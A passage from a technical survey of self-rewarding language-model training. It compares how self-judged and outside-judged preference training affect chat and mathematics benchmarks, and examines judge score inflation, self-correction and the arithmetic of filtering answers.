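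The appendices contain the judge prompts, training settings, further measures of the judge's agreement with GPT-4 and with people, and the tests of length control. There are no results for GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval. MT-Bench scores are split only by turn, with no separate scores for the mathematics and coding questions. The first-turn score rose from 8.32 to 8.74, and the second-turn score fell from 7.91 to 7.84.

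In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Meta-Rewarding on questions with exact answers, as a comparison for their own method, in which several models judge each other. They started from the best of ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each further trained on a different kind of data. They apparently trained on each benchmark's own practice questions, without gold labels.

| | Before | After Meta-Rewarding |
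|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (659 questions) | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| MATH, levels 1–2 (665 questions) | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| MATH, level 3 (565 questions) | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| MATH, levels 4–5 (1,269 questions) | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| Chat answers, scored out of ten | 5.36 | 5.49 |

Accuracy across all the MATH questions fell from about 32.6% to 32.3%. If the training prompts were mathematical, a shortage of mathematics in the training data cannot explain this result, though it might explain the result of the original self-rewarding experiment.

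But the chat score hardly moved either, so the repeat does not reproduce the contrast between chat and mathematics. Its training was lighter than Wu and colleagues', with one pass over the data per round and a fifth of their learning rate. Those settings can still have an effect, since Jiang and colleagues' own method reached 81.3% on GSM8K and 7.12 on chat with them, although they used validation questions to pick its best model from 80 candidates.

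### Whether the judge improved

Wu and colleagues measured the judge in three ways. First, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers by the original Llama 3, kept the 170 pairs on which its verdict was the same in both orders, and had the self-judge score those answers. Second, the self-judge scored seven answers, and they checked whether GPT-4 also preferred the best one to the worst. Third, they compared the judge with human rankings in Open Assistant. Ties count as half in the GPT-4 comparisons.

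| Agreement with | GPT-4, on pairs GPT-4 had labelled | GPT-4, on pairs the judge chose | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.95% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
| After the judging examples | 51.48% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| Meta-judge, round 1 | 56.54% | 60.06% | 57.73% |
| Meta-judge, round 2 | 55.05% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
| Meta-judge, round 3 | 58.63% | 63.43% | 63.35% |
| Meta-judge, round 4 | 57.44% | 64.50% | 62.96% |
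| No meta-judge, round 4 | 52.97% | 64.44% | 61.48% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the judge had improved, as measured against both GPT-4 and people. The round-two results give this some support. The judge agreed with GPT-4 on 72.34% of self-chosen pairs, excluding ties, compared with 60.00% without the meta-judge, and its agreement with people was the highest of any version.

The gains look much smaller by the end of training. On the pairs GPT-4 had labelled, the final judge was 1.5 points better than the untrained model, a difference of two or three pairs out of 170. Agreement rose further on pairs that each judge chose for itself, but the version without a meta-judge finished at the same level. A judge would also score higher on this test if it picked pairs with more obvious contrasts, even if it got no better at close comparisons. Obvious contrasts make cleaner training pairs, though,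 so the rise may still have helped the chat results.

The judge's agreement with people improved at first, then returned almost exactly to its starting point. The earlier version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) acknowledged that this improvement was "not sustained over later training iterations", probably because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. It also acknowledged that the judge had improved little at judging answers the model had not written itself. The published version leaves out both statements, though the figures are the same. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the improvements as slowing in later rounds, which understates the decline in agreement with people.

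Even if a judge's agreement with people lasted, it would depend on which people rated the answers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

### How the scores became inflated

In the first round, when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time. After one more round of training, it did so 97.68% of the time, so ranking the judgments by Elo was almost the same as sorting them by score. A meta-judge that evaluated the reasoning would prefer the higher score this consistently only if nearly all of the judge's mistakes had been too harsh.

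Position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, the one shown first won 47.79% of the time in the first round and 87.75% in the second.

Training on these choices made the judge give higher scores. After two rounds, its mean score for the same set of answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five.

If the meta-judge nearly always prefers the higher score, the stage meant to improve the judge could instead train it to overlook mathematical errors. In the coach problem, suppose that eight of the eleven judgments of the wrong answer miss the mistake and give the answer 4, while the other three catch it and give the answer 2. Because the scores vary a lot, this answer is likely to be chosen for judge training. The meta-judge would then pick one of the eight judgments that missed the mistake, and DPO would make the model more likely to judge that way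 again. Wu and colleagues' prompts were mostly not mathematical, so how often this happened is unknown.

Inflation also limits how often the judge can mark an answer down heavily. With a mean score of 4.1 out of 5, it deducts 0.9 points on average, so at most 45% of its judgments can deduct two points or more. With a mean of 4.7, the average deduction is 0.3 points and the limit is 15%. In the coach problem, the terse right answer beat the wrong one only if the judge deducted at least two points for the mistake. These limits apply to the chat answers that Wu and colleagues measured. The judge might be stricter with mathematics, but nothing in its training encouraged that.

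Even when scores are high, a judge can still rank answers if it gives better ones slightly higher scores. The trained judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric uses whole points, and Wu and colleagues noted that these fractional scores helped to separate good answers. They still listed saturation as a limitation of the method, because answers close to full marks often tied and further progress became hard to detect. They suggested using a more detailed scoring system or comparing answers directly.

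Later work on other tasks found similar problems. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, reports that judges scoring one translation at a time often give the maximum score, which leaves little difference between candidates to learn from. *MetaRubric* (2026) shows that rising scores can also mislead when the judge is a separate model. It trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The judge's scores rose during training, but stricter checks found that the answers met fewer of the criteria, partly because the judge gave credit for information that was missing.

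### Why more self-judgment adds no facts about correctness

Agreement between two judges doesn't show how often either is right. Suppose each picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still right only 70% of the time. A self-judge could therefore agree more with GPT-4 by learning its bias toward a certain style, or by missing the same errors.

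Judges do make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language-model judges with gold labels on 1,000 items, in a task that included recognising contradictions. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

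where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the labels.

Eleven judgments by one model probably overlap even more than those of nine different models, and averaging can't correct an error that all eleven share. Wu and colleagues chose eleven because larger numbers agreed with human judgments no better, and sometimes worse, in early trials.

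The meta-judge has the same limitation. It reads the same question and answer with the same knowledge of mathematics, and the rubric it applies has no criterion for correctness. Training uses no gold labels, test results or reference solutions after the judging examples, which came from rankings of chat answers and so carry little information about mathematics.

Judging the judgments could still help in principle. It is easier to check a judgment's claim that the passengers leaving at the second stop should be a third of 42 than to find the mistake unaided. A careful meta-judge could reward the judgments that identify the error, which would train the judge to detect it more reliably and make better use of the model's existing knowledge. This requires a meta-judge that follows the reasons given, but the one in this experiment came to follow the score instead.

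Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *J-Zero* that training a judge inside its own loop "appears circular", so they labelled the judge's training pairs by how the answers were produced, without using the judge's scores. In one kind of pair, they labelled an answer from the model they were training to solve tasks as better than one from the model they were training to invent hard tasks. In the other, they labelled an answer assembled from solved subtasks as better than a single attempt. These labels could also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, though in more than half from the fourth round onward.

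Their judge also started as an existing reward model, so it brought in information from outside the loop. Training raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of judges, by 3.70 points in chat, 1.24 in mathematics and 0.34 in code. Compared with a fixed judge, the improving judge also helped the models it trained more on open-ended benchmarks (4.4 points) than on a group of checkable ones that included mathematics (1.7 points).

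## Repeats on newer models and runs with an outside judge

The flat mathematics score in the original self-rewarding experiment could have come from the model, Llama 2 70B, from the self-judging or from something else in the training. GSM8K scores also stayed almost unchanged in repeats on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The same happened in a run on Llama 3 8B with a separate, larger model as the judge, at least when the trained model could show its working. Mathematics scores can therefore stay flat without self-judging, although a self-judge may still do harm when most training prompts are mathematical.

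### Llama 3.1 8B

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop as a baseline for their own method. They trained the base Llama 3.1 8B model on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and 1,871 judging examples. GPT-4o scored the answers in the judging examples, so the self-judge began with some help from a stronger model. They then ran four rounds of self-judged training with the original five-point rubric.

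| | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.73% | 53.0% | 22.0% |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 13.29% | 53.2% | 23.2% |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 17.00% | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 17.54% | 54.9% | 23.8% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 19.92% | 55.0% | 23.8% |
| Temporal self-rewarding, round 1 | 20.48% | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| Temporal self-rewarding, round 2 | 27.94% | 56.3% | 26.2% |

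The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, but GPT-4o did the grading, so they are not directly comparable with scores from the usual GPT-4 Turbo grader.

Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the chat score more than doubled. The GSM8K score rose by two points, or 26 questions, about 1.5 standard errors by the paired estimate. The HumanEval score rose by three programs out of 164, about half a standard error. Neither the small rise in mathematics here nor the small fall in the original experiment is clearly different from no change.

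The chat gain also appeared on other models. Self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 19.96% to 35.57%, that of Qwen2.5-7B from 11.45% to 21.53% and that of Mistral 7B from 12.72% to 25.48%. Llama 3.2 3B barely improved, from 2.99% to 3.37%. Wang and colleagues gave no mathematics or code scores for these four models.

### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

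Wang and colleagues thought that self-rewarding was losing its training signal because the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones, which makes the two answers in a pair hard to tell apart. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size over the rounds. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

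The DPO gradient shows why this matters:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla\log p(\text{chosen}) - \nabla\log p(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here w is the weight described earlier, which lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the difference between two directions of change, one that makes the chosen answer more likely and one that makes the rejected answer more likely. If the answers are close paraphrases, the two directions nearly coincide and their difference is small. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of the bracket is at most C times the distance between the two internal representations, where C is a finite number that depends on the pair, so the gradient goes to zero as the distance does.

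Their remedy keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different stages of training.

1. The current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
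4. If the current model scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces the chosen one.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the next model.

Each round trains two models, so Wang and colleagues ran two rounds instead of four to keep the total computation similar. The chat score reached 27.94%. A version without the future model reached 25.73% in four rounds, so most of the improvement over ordinary self-rewarding came from the old rejected answers.

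The remedy helped much less on tasks that have checkable answers. On GSM8K, the final model scored 3.3 points above the starting model, which is 2.4 paired standard errors and probably a real gain. Wang and colleagues called its 1.3-point lead over ordinary self-rewarding substantial, but that lead is only about one standard error. On HumanEval, the final model solved seven more programs than the starting model and four more than ordinary self-rewarding, and both differences could be due to chance.

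In the first round, before the answers had converged, the chat score rose by 4.6 points and the GSM8K score by 0.2. A vanishing gradient can explain why training slows down, but not why chat improved so much more than mathematics.

Similar answers may not be a fault in a mathematical pair. Two solutions to the coach problem could match word for word until one takes a third of 42 and the other a third of 48. That pair isolates the mistake, and training on it would be useful if the judge labelled it correctly. Using the starting model's answers as the rejected ones, by contrast, may teach the newer model's style, and some of those rejected answers will be terse but right.

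### Mistral 7B

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested chat and mathematics on two versions of Mistral 7B, a raw model they had fine-tuned themselves and Mistral's own Instruct version. They ran three rounds, each with 4,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions.

The experiments also compared the usual self-judge with an implicit judge, the DPO reward (β times the log-ratio), which can be calculated without prompting the model for a judgment. The outside judge was Skywork, a reward model trained on other preference data. The last method, self-consistent internal rewards, trains the model's two internal judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do.

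| Model and judge | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, self-judge | 6.35 → 7.22% | 10.65 → 10.74% | 965 → 1,192 | 35.41 → 35.63% |
| Mistral 7B, implicit judge | 6.35 → 11.43% | 10.66 → 14.15% | 952 → 1,390 | 37.45 → 37.68% |
| Mistral 7B, outside judge | 5.89 → 10.68% | 10.18 → 15.91% | 945 → 1,291 | 37.23 → 35.10% |
| Mistral 7B, self-consistent | 5.96 → 23.85% | 10.81 → 24.92% | 953 → 1,941 | 36.62 → 36.47% |
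| Instruct, self-judge | 16.14 → 28.44% | 23.52 → 24.01% | 1,549 → 2,871 | 49.43 → 49.81% |
| Instruct, self-consistent | 17.64 → 35.90% | 22.06 → 35.02% | 1,576 → 2,161 | 49.20 → 48.92% |

On the Instruct model, self-judging raised the raw win rate by 12.3 points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.5, so most of the final raw gain came from longer answers. The length-controlled rate was 26.74% after the first round, then fell as the answers grew longer.

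The raw Mistral model gained almost nothing from self-judging, probably because its judge was too weak. Zhou and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. The raw model's self-judge was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the Instruct model's was right about 60% of the time. The self-judge and the implicit judge also disagreed on about half of all pairs.

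The self-consistent method corrected some of this, and its chat gains of 13 to 14 points remained after controlling for length. GSM8K scores still did not change, so better judging of chat answers was evidently not enough to improve mathematics here. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a small learning rate and to training data that had little in common with the test.

The largest GSM8K change in the table is a fall of 2.1 points, in a run with the outside judge. That is about 1.6 paired standard errors, so it too could be chance. The raw model's four starting scores, measured before any preference training, also vary by about as much, from 35.41% to 37.45%.

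Chat gains from self-judging don't always last, either. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a self-judge as a baseline on a Llama 3 8B model already trained with DPO. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 18.20% to 21.80% in two rounds, then dropped to 16.86% in the third. They suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop, and they tested only chat.

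### Llama 3 8B with an outside judge

In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a team from Meta, Berkeley and New York University trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write private thoughts before answering. To measure the effect of the thoughts, they also trained a version that answered directly. This baseline works as a control for self-judging because the judge was a separate model, the Self-Taught Evaluator, built on the much larger Llama 3 70B. The prompts came from the synthetic pool used in the original self-rewarding experiment.

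With an outside judge, the direct version's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose 17.7 points in four rounds, from 24.9% to 42.6%. It peaked at 43.6% in the third round. When the same model judged itself in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, without the meta-judge, it gained 12.6 points in four rounds.

The researchers then tested GSM8K in two ways. One used the ordinary problems. The other added an instruction to output only the number.

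| | Ordinary prompt | Answer-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 79.2% | 69.7% |
| Direct answers, after four rounds | 77.6% | 51.3% |
| With thoughts, before training | 77.1% | 57.2% |
| With thoughts, synthetic prompts | 78.2% | 21.4% |
| With thoughts, UltraFeedback prompts | 78.5% | 10.2% |

The direct version lost 18.4 points (about 243 questions) in answer-only mode, which is far too many to be due to chance. With the ordinary prompt it lost 1.6 points (21 questions), which could easily be due to chance.

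The two results measure different things. The researchers noticed that the untrained Llama 3 often wrote down some arithmetic even when told to give only the number. On the coach problem, it might answer "48 − 12 + 6 = 42, 42 − 14 = 28". A model that obeyed the instruction would write only "28" and have to do every step without writing it down, which is much harder. Training that made the model better at following instructions could therefore lower its answer-only score without making it worse at mathematics.

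Another possible explanation is that training damaged the model's ability to calculate in so little space. Counting how many answers still contained arithmetic before and after training would help separate the two explanations, but the published results don't include those counts. Either way, the answer-only score is a poor measure of general problem-solving ability, since the model in the last row of the table got 78.5% right when it could answer freely.

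*Thinking LLMs* attributes the drop to a set-up unsuited to mathematics, and notes that only 2.2% of the training prompts were mathematical. That figure is for UltraFeedback, the prompt collection used in the later experiments. The direct version in the table was trained on the synthetic prompts, whose share of mathematics is unknown but probably small.

Other experiments with outside labels also show that chat training can lower a mathematics score. *FocalPO* (2025) reports that GSM8K and MMLU scores fell after ordinary DPO on chat preferences, and calls this an alignment tax. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score dropped notably when the most difficult pairs were left out of the training data. It attributes the drop to the loss of these pairs, which were often mathematical, and to the test accepting answers only in a particular format. Putting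 some of the difficult pairs back reduced the drop.

Mathematics scores also stay flat or fall after chat training when a larger model does the judging, so this result is poor evidence that a model misjudges its own solutions. But these experiments don't show that it judges them well, because they probably involved too little mathematics to test this. The outside judges also lacked reference solutions and may have misgraded mathematics. To isolate the effect of self-judging, experimenters would need to train on mathematics prompts and change only the source of the labels.

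Wang and colleagues changed only the judge, replacing the self-judge with a separate judging model, Auto-J, but they tested the result only on chat. Even there, the benefit of a separate judge depended on the benchmark. After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 19.92% with the self-judge, 20.95% with the 6B version of Auto-J and 19.59% with the 13B version. On Arena-Hard, the 13B judge did better, with 13.8 against 8.8.

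### EVOLVE and a gain in both chat and mathematics

The clearest apparent exception is EVOLVE, a method that teaches a model to revise its own answers. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*. The model writes an answer and three successive revisions, and a judge's scores determine which versions become the training pair.

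That judge is a separate Skywork reward model, about the same size as the model being trained and from the same family as the outside judge in the Mistral experiment. Zeng and colleagues also used it to run ordinary iterative DPO, where the model writes separate answers instead of revisions. The scores below are for direct answers, without revision at test time.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MATH |
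|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.9% | 60.9% | 18.2% |
| then DPO on existing chat pairs | 17.9% | 66.3% | 35.1% |
| then two rounds with the Skywork judge | 34.1% | 68.4% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning that includes revision | 15.9% | 64.3% | 32.8% |
| then EVOLVE on existing chat pairs | 19.1% | 68.3% | 38.3% |
| then two rounds with the Skywork judge | 45.0% | 71.9% | 48.7% |

In the two judged rounds, EVOLVE gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH, both more than chance would explain. Ordinary DPO with the same judge gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH. The outside judge alone therefore explains little of EVOLVE's MATH gain, most of which seems to come from learning to revise.

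The earlier rows warrant more caution. DPO on existing chat pairs nearly doubled the ordinary model's MATH score, from 18.2% to 35.1%, but chat pairs are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. Before DPO, it may have known how to solve many of these problems but written too little working, or put its answers in a form the marking program missed.

EVOLVE's two judged rounds used 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. If 2.2% of them were mathematical, the rounds included only about 330 mathematical prompts, yet the MATH score rose by ten points. Having few mathematical prompts makes a gain less likely, but one is still possible if the training teaches a habit that also helps with mathematics, such as checking and improving a draft.

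Zeng and colleagues also tried a version with no judge, which treated the last revision as better than the first answer. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.1% to 28.4% in two rounds. Ordinary self-rewarding rose from 17.9% to 19.3%, then fell to 18.2%. The Skywork model's preferences matched only about half of the labels in the self-rewarding pairs, which suggests that the self-judge's choices were close to random even on chat answers. Zeng and colleagues did not test either version on mathematics, so EVOLVE offers no example of self-judging improving mathematical performance.

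### Qwen3-8B

Newer self-judging methods can still improve a much stronger chat model. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B from 52.37% to 59.90% without outside labels. Average answer length fell slightly, so the gain did not come from longer answers.

SERL uses reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier methods used DPO. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair several times, in both orders. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins. Comparisons count only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and a shorter winner gets a larger reward.

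On the same model, ordinary self-rewarding finished at 51.29%, about a point below where it started, and Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73%. Ou and colleagues removed the initial training on judging examples from both methods because it would have brought in outside information, so these results don't show how the full methods would perform on Qwen3-8B.

Ou and colleagues tested SERL on general chat, news summaries and story writing, but not on mathematics or code. They designed it for tasks without definite answers and regard mathematics and code as suitable for training with checkable rewards.

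SERL also trains the judge, by rewarding each comparison that agrees with the overall ranking and penalising each one that disagrees. This helped with chat, where the score fell to 54.50% without it, but it could cause trouble in mathematics. If the judge misses an error in most comparisons and the flawed solution ranks first, SERL penalises the few comparisons in which the judge caught the error.

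## How much a model gains by filtering its own answers

The training experiments can't show whether a model's scores carry any information about which of its answers are right, because too much else changes during training. A more direct test leaves the model unchanged, discards the answers the model rejects and measures how much more accurate the remaining answers are. In the largest such test, from December 2024, filtering usually raised accuracy on GSM8K by about two to four points when medium-sized and large models explained their verdicts. Two earlier experiments had suggested that using a model's own judgment doesn't improve its results, or even makes them worse.

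### Asking a model to correct its answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes and then answer again using the review. In one version, the researchers used gold labels to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

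| GSM8K accuracy | First answer | Up to two reviews, with gold labels | Two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | – | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 62.0% | – | 36.5% |

When gold labels determine which answers a model reconsiders, accuracy cannot fall, because the model never reconsiders a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on these labels. Without the labels, accuracy fell for every model they tested.

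GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test questions, and its score fell by about 16, which could be chance. The other models answered a random 200 of the questions. Llama 2's score fell by 51 and GPT-4's by 13. GPT-4 began with only nine wrong answers, so even if it corrected all nine, it must have changed 22 right answers to wrong ones, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven result.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But accuracy can fall even when a model's judgment is fairly good, as a formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes clear:

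$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Here, a is the starting accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, r must be 21 times as large as h for revision to break even. A model that repaired half of its wrong answers would still lose accuracy if it spoiled more than 2.4% of its right answers.

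Zhang tested 29 open models, and revision lowered GSM8K accuracy in 10 of 28 cases. It helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, which corrected 130 of 270 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,049 right answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points from a starting accuracy of 17.4%. The similar Llama 3 8B scored 79.2% in the "Thinking LLMs" experiment, so revision may mainly have fixed answers that stopped too early or that the marking program couldn't read.

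The wording of the review prompt also matters. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that one of the earlier prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. They instead asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate one, and they turned off random sampling. GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 94.5% to 89.5% with the old prompt but rose to 95% with the neutral one. The neutral prompt raised the average score of each of four models across six benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

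The two sets of results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Huang and colleagues also tried a milder prompt, which asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct. Its score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question out of 200. If Liu and colleagues also used 200 questions, as their half-point scores suggest, their model gained only one. A neutral prompt therefore prevents most of the damage to a strong model, but neither experiment shows much benefit on GSM8K.

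Liu and colleagues reported larger gains for Qwen2.5. The 14B version rose from 74.5% to 88.6%, but it started below the 3B version's 85.2%, so something other than weak mathematics probably hurt its first answers. In later work, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains without outside help, particularly on complex tasks, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that other studies found limited or unstable gains.

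### Choosing among its own answers

Self-correction requires a model both to spot an error and to write a better answer. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested only the model's ability to judge answers. A model wrote several answers to a question, then compared them all together and picked the one it judged best. They compared the accuracy of its choice with that of an answer drawn at random from the same set.

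| GSM8K accuracy | Random answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct version | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 94.3% |

Choosing among their own answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 0.76 points across all 14 models. The researchers also tested trivia, truthfulness and chat. They reported a statistically significant advantage for choosing in only two of 56 comparisons, both in trivia. Stronger models tended to choose better.

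The test was not sensitive enough to rule out a modest ability. Llama 2 70B gained 2.2 points on GSM8K with a p-value of 0.12, which implies that the test would usually have missed a real gain of less than about three points. The researchers also gave the model the score of its worst answer when it failed to name its choice in a readable form. They reported that such failures were usually under 5%, but these could account for some of the losses.

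Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers easier to recognise by multiplying or dividing them by 100. This improved the choices of every model they tested on GSM8K. So the models had some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but had trouble detecting their own mistakes.

A later experiment with planted errors fits this explanation. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped each model after the first 100 tokens of a solution, roughly 75 words. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a swapped operator. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

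| GSM8K accuracy | Undisturbed | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B recovered from planted errors in many cases, without a prompt to check its work or special training in long reasoning. In one problem, the altered solution calculated overtime at 1.5 times the normal rate. The model wrote that the question gave 1.2 times and corrected the calculation. Reasoning models did much better. But Silver and colleagues acknowledged that planted errors may be unusually easy to notice, because they are not mistakes the model was likely to make. A misplaced decimal point clashes with the rest of the solution, whereas a wrong solution based on a misreading of the question can be consistent throughout.

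Self-judged training always involves the model's own mistakes, but it requires less of the model than picking the single best answer. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that the self-rewarding loop only needs to rank a high-scoring answer above a low-scoring one, so their results don't rule it out. They did suspect that weak judging was one reason the loop's gains shrank after a few rounds.

### The arithmetic of filtering

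How much a filter helps depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. The judge accepts a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the right answers and a share FPR (the false acceptance rate) of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones.

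| FPR | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after filtering | Share of verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 540 | 360 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 540 | 240 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 540 | 80 | 87% | 86% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of TPR to FPR. Here the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and ratios of 1, 1.5 and 4.5 turn them into 1.5, 2.25 and 6.75 to 1. The judge in the first row gives the correct verdict 58% of the time, but filtering with it doesn't improve accuracy because it accepts the same share of right and wrong answers. If a judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, filtering lowers accuracy.

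*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that the same formula applies when the model writes new answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) fixes the number of attempts and counts it as a failure if the judge accepts none. With four attempts and an FPR of 0.2, the judge in the example rejects all four answers about 2% of the time, so the model succeeds on 85% of problems instead of 87%. This assumes that the judge's errors on different answers to a problem are independent, which is doubtful if the answers reflect the same misunderstanding.

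Real gains are also smaller because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the 60% average comes from two problems, one that the model always solves and one that it solves 20% of the time. The best judge in the table can't improve accuracy on the first, but raises it from 20% to 53% on the second, so the average rises to 76%, well short of 87%. Filtering can't help on a problem that the model always gets wrong, whatever the judge.

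On hard problems, most of the answers the judge accepts may be wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the same judge accepts 4.5 right answers and 19 wrong ones out of every hundred, so 81% of the accepted answers are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern and supports it with checks by human experts, who found more false acceptances among problems that had needed more attempts to produce an accepted answer. Language-model judges that repeated the check underestimated the false acceptances.

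Judges can also be far more lenient than the example assumes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), on questions about medical images, found that the odds of a model misjudging its own answer were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers, that ratio would mean accepting 86% of wrong ones (an FPR of 0.86), and filtering would raise accuracy from 60% to only 61%.

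### Measuring the gap in *Mind the Gap*

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used the benefit of filtering as their measure of how much a model can improve itself. They defined the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the filtered or reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the unfiltered ones:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Model f writes the answers and model g judges them; in self-judging, f and g are the same model. J is average accuracy, û_g is the score that g gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight. For a simple filter, w is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The expression f[w(û_g)] describes the answers of f after reweighting, separately for each problem. The three judges in the arithmetic example have gaps of 0, 9 and 27 points.

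A gap of one point means more for a model at 98% than for a model at 50%, because little room remains and the remaining errors may be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap. If a is the model's accuracy on one problem before filtering and a′ its accuracy afterwards, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \text{average over problems of } \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

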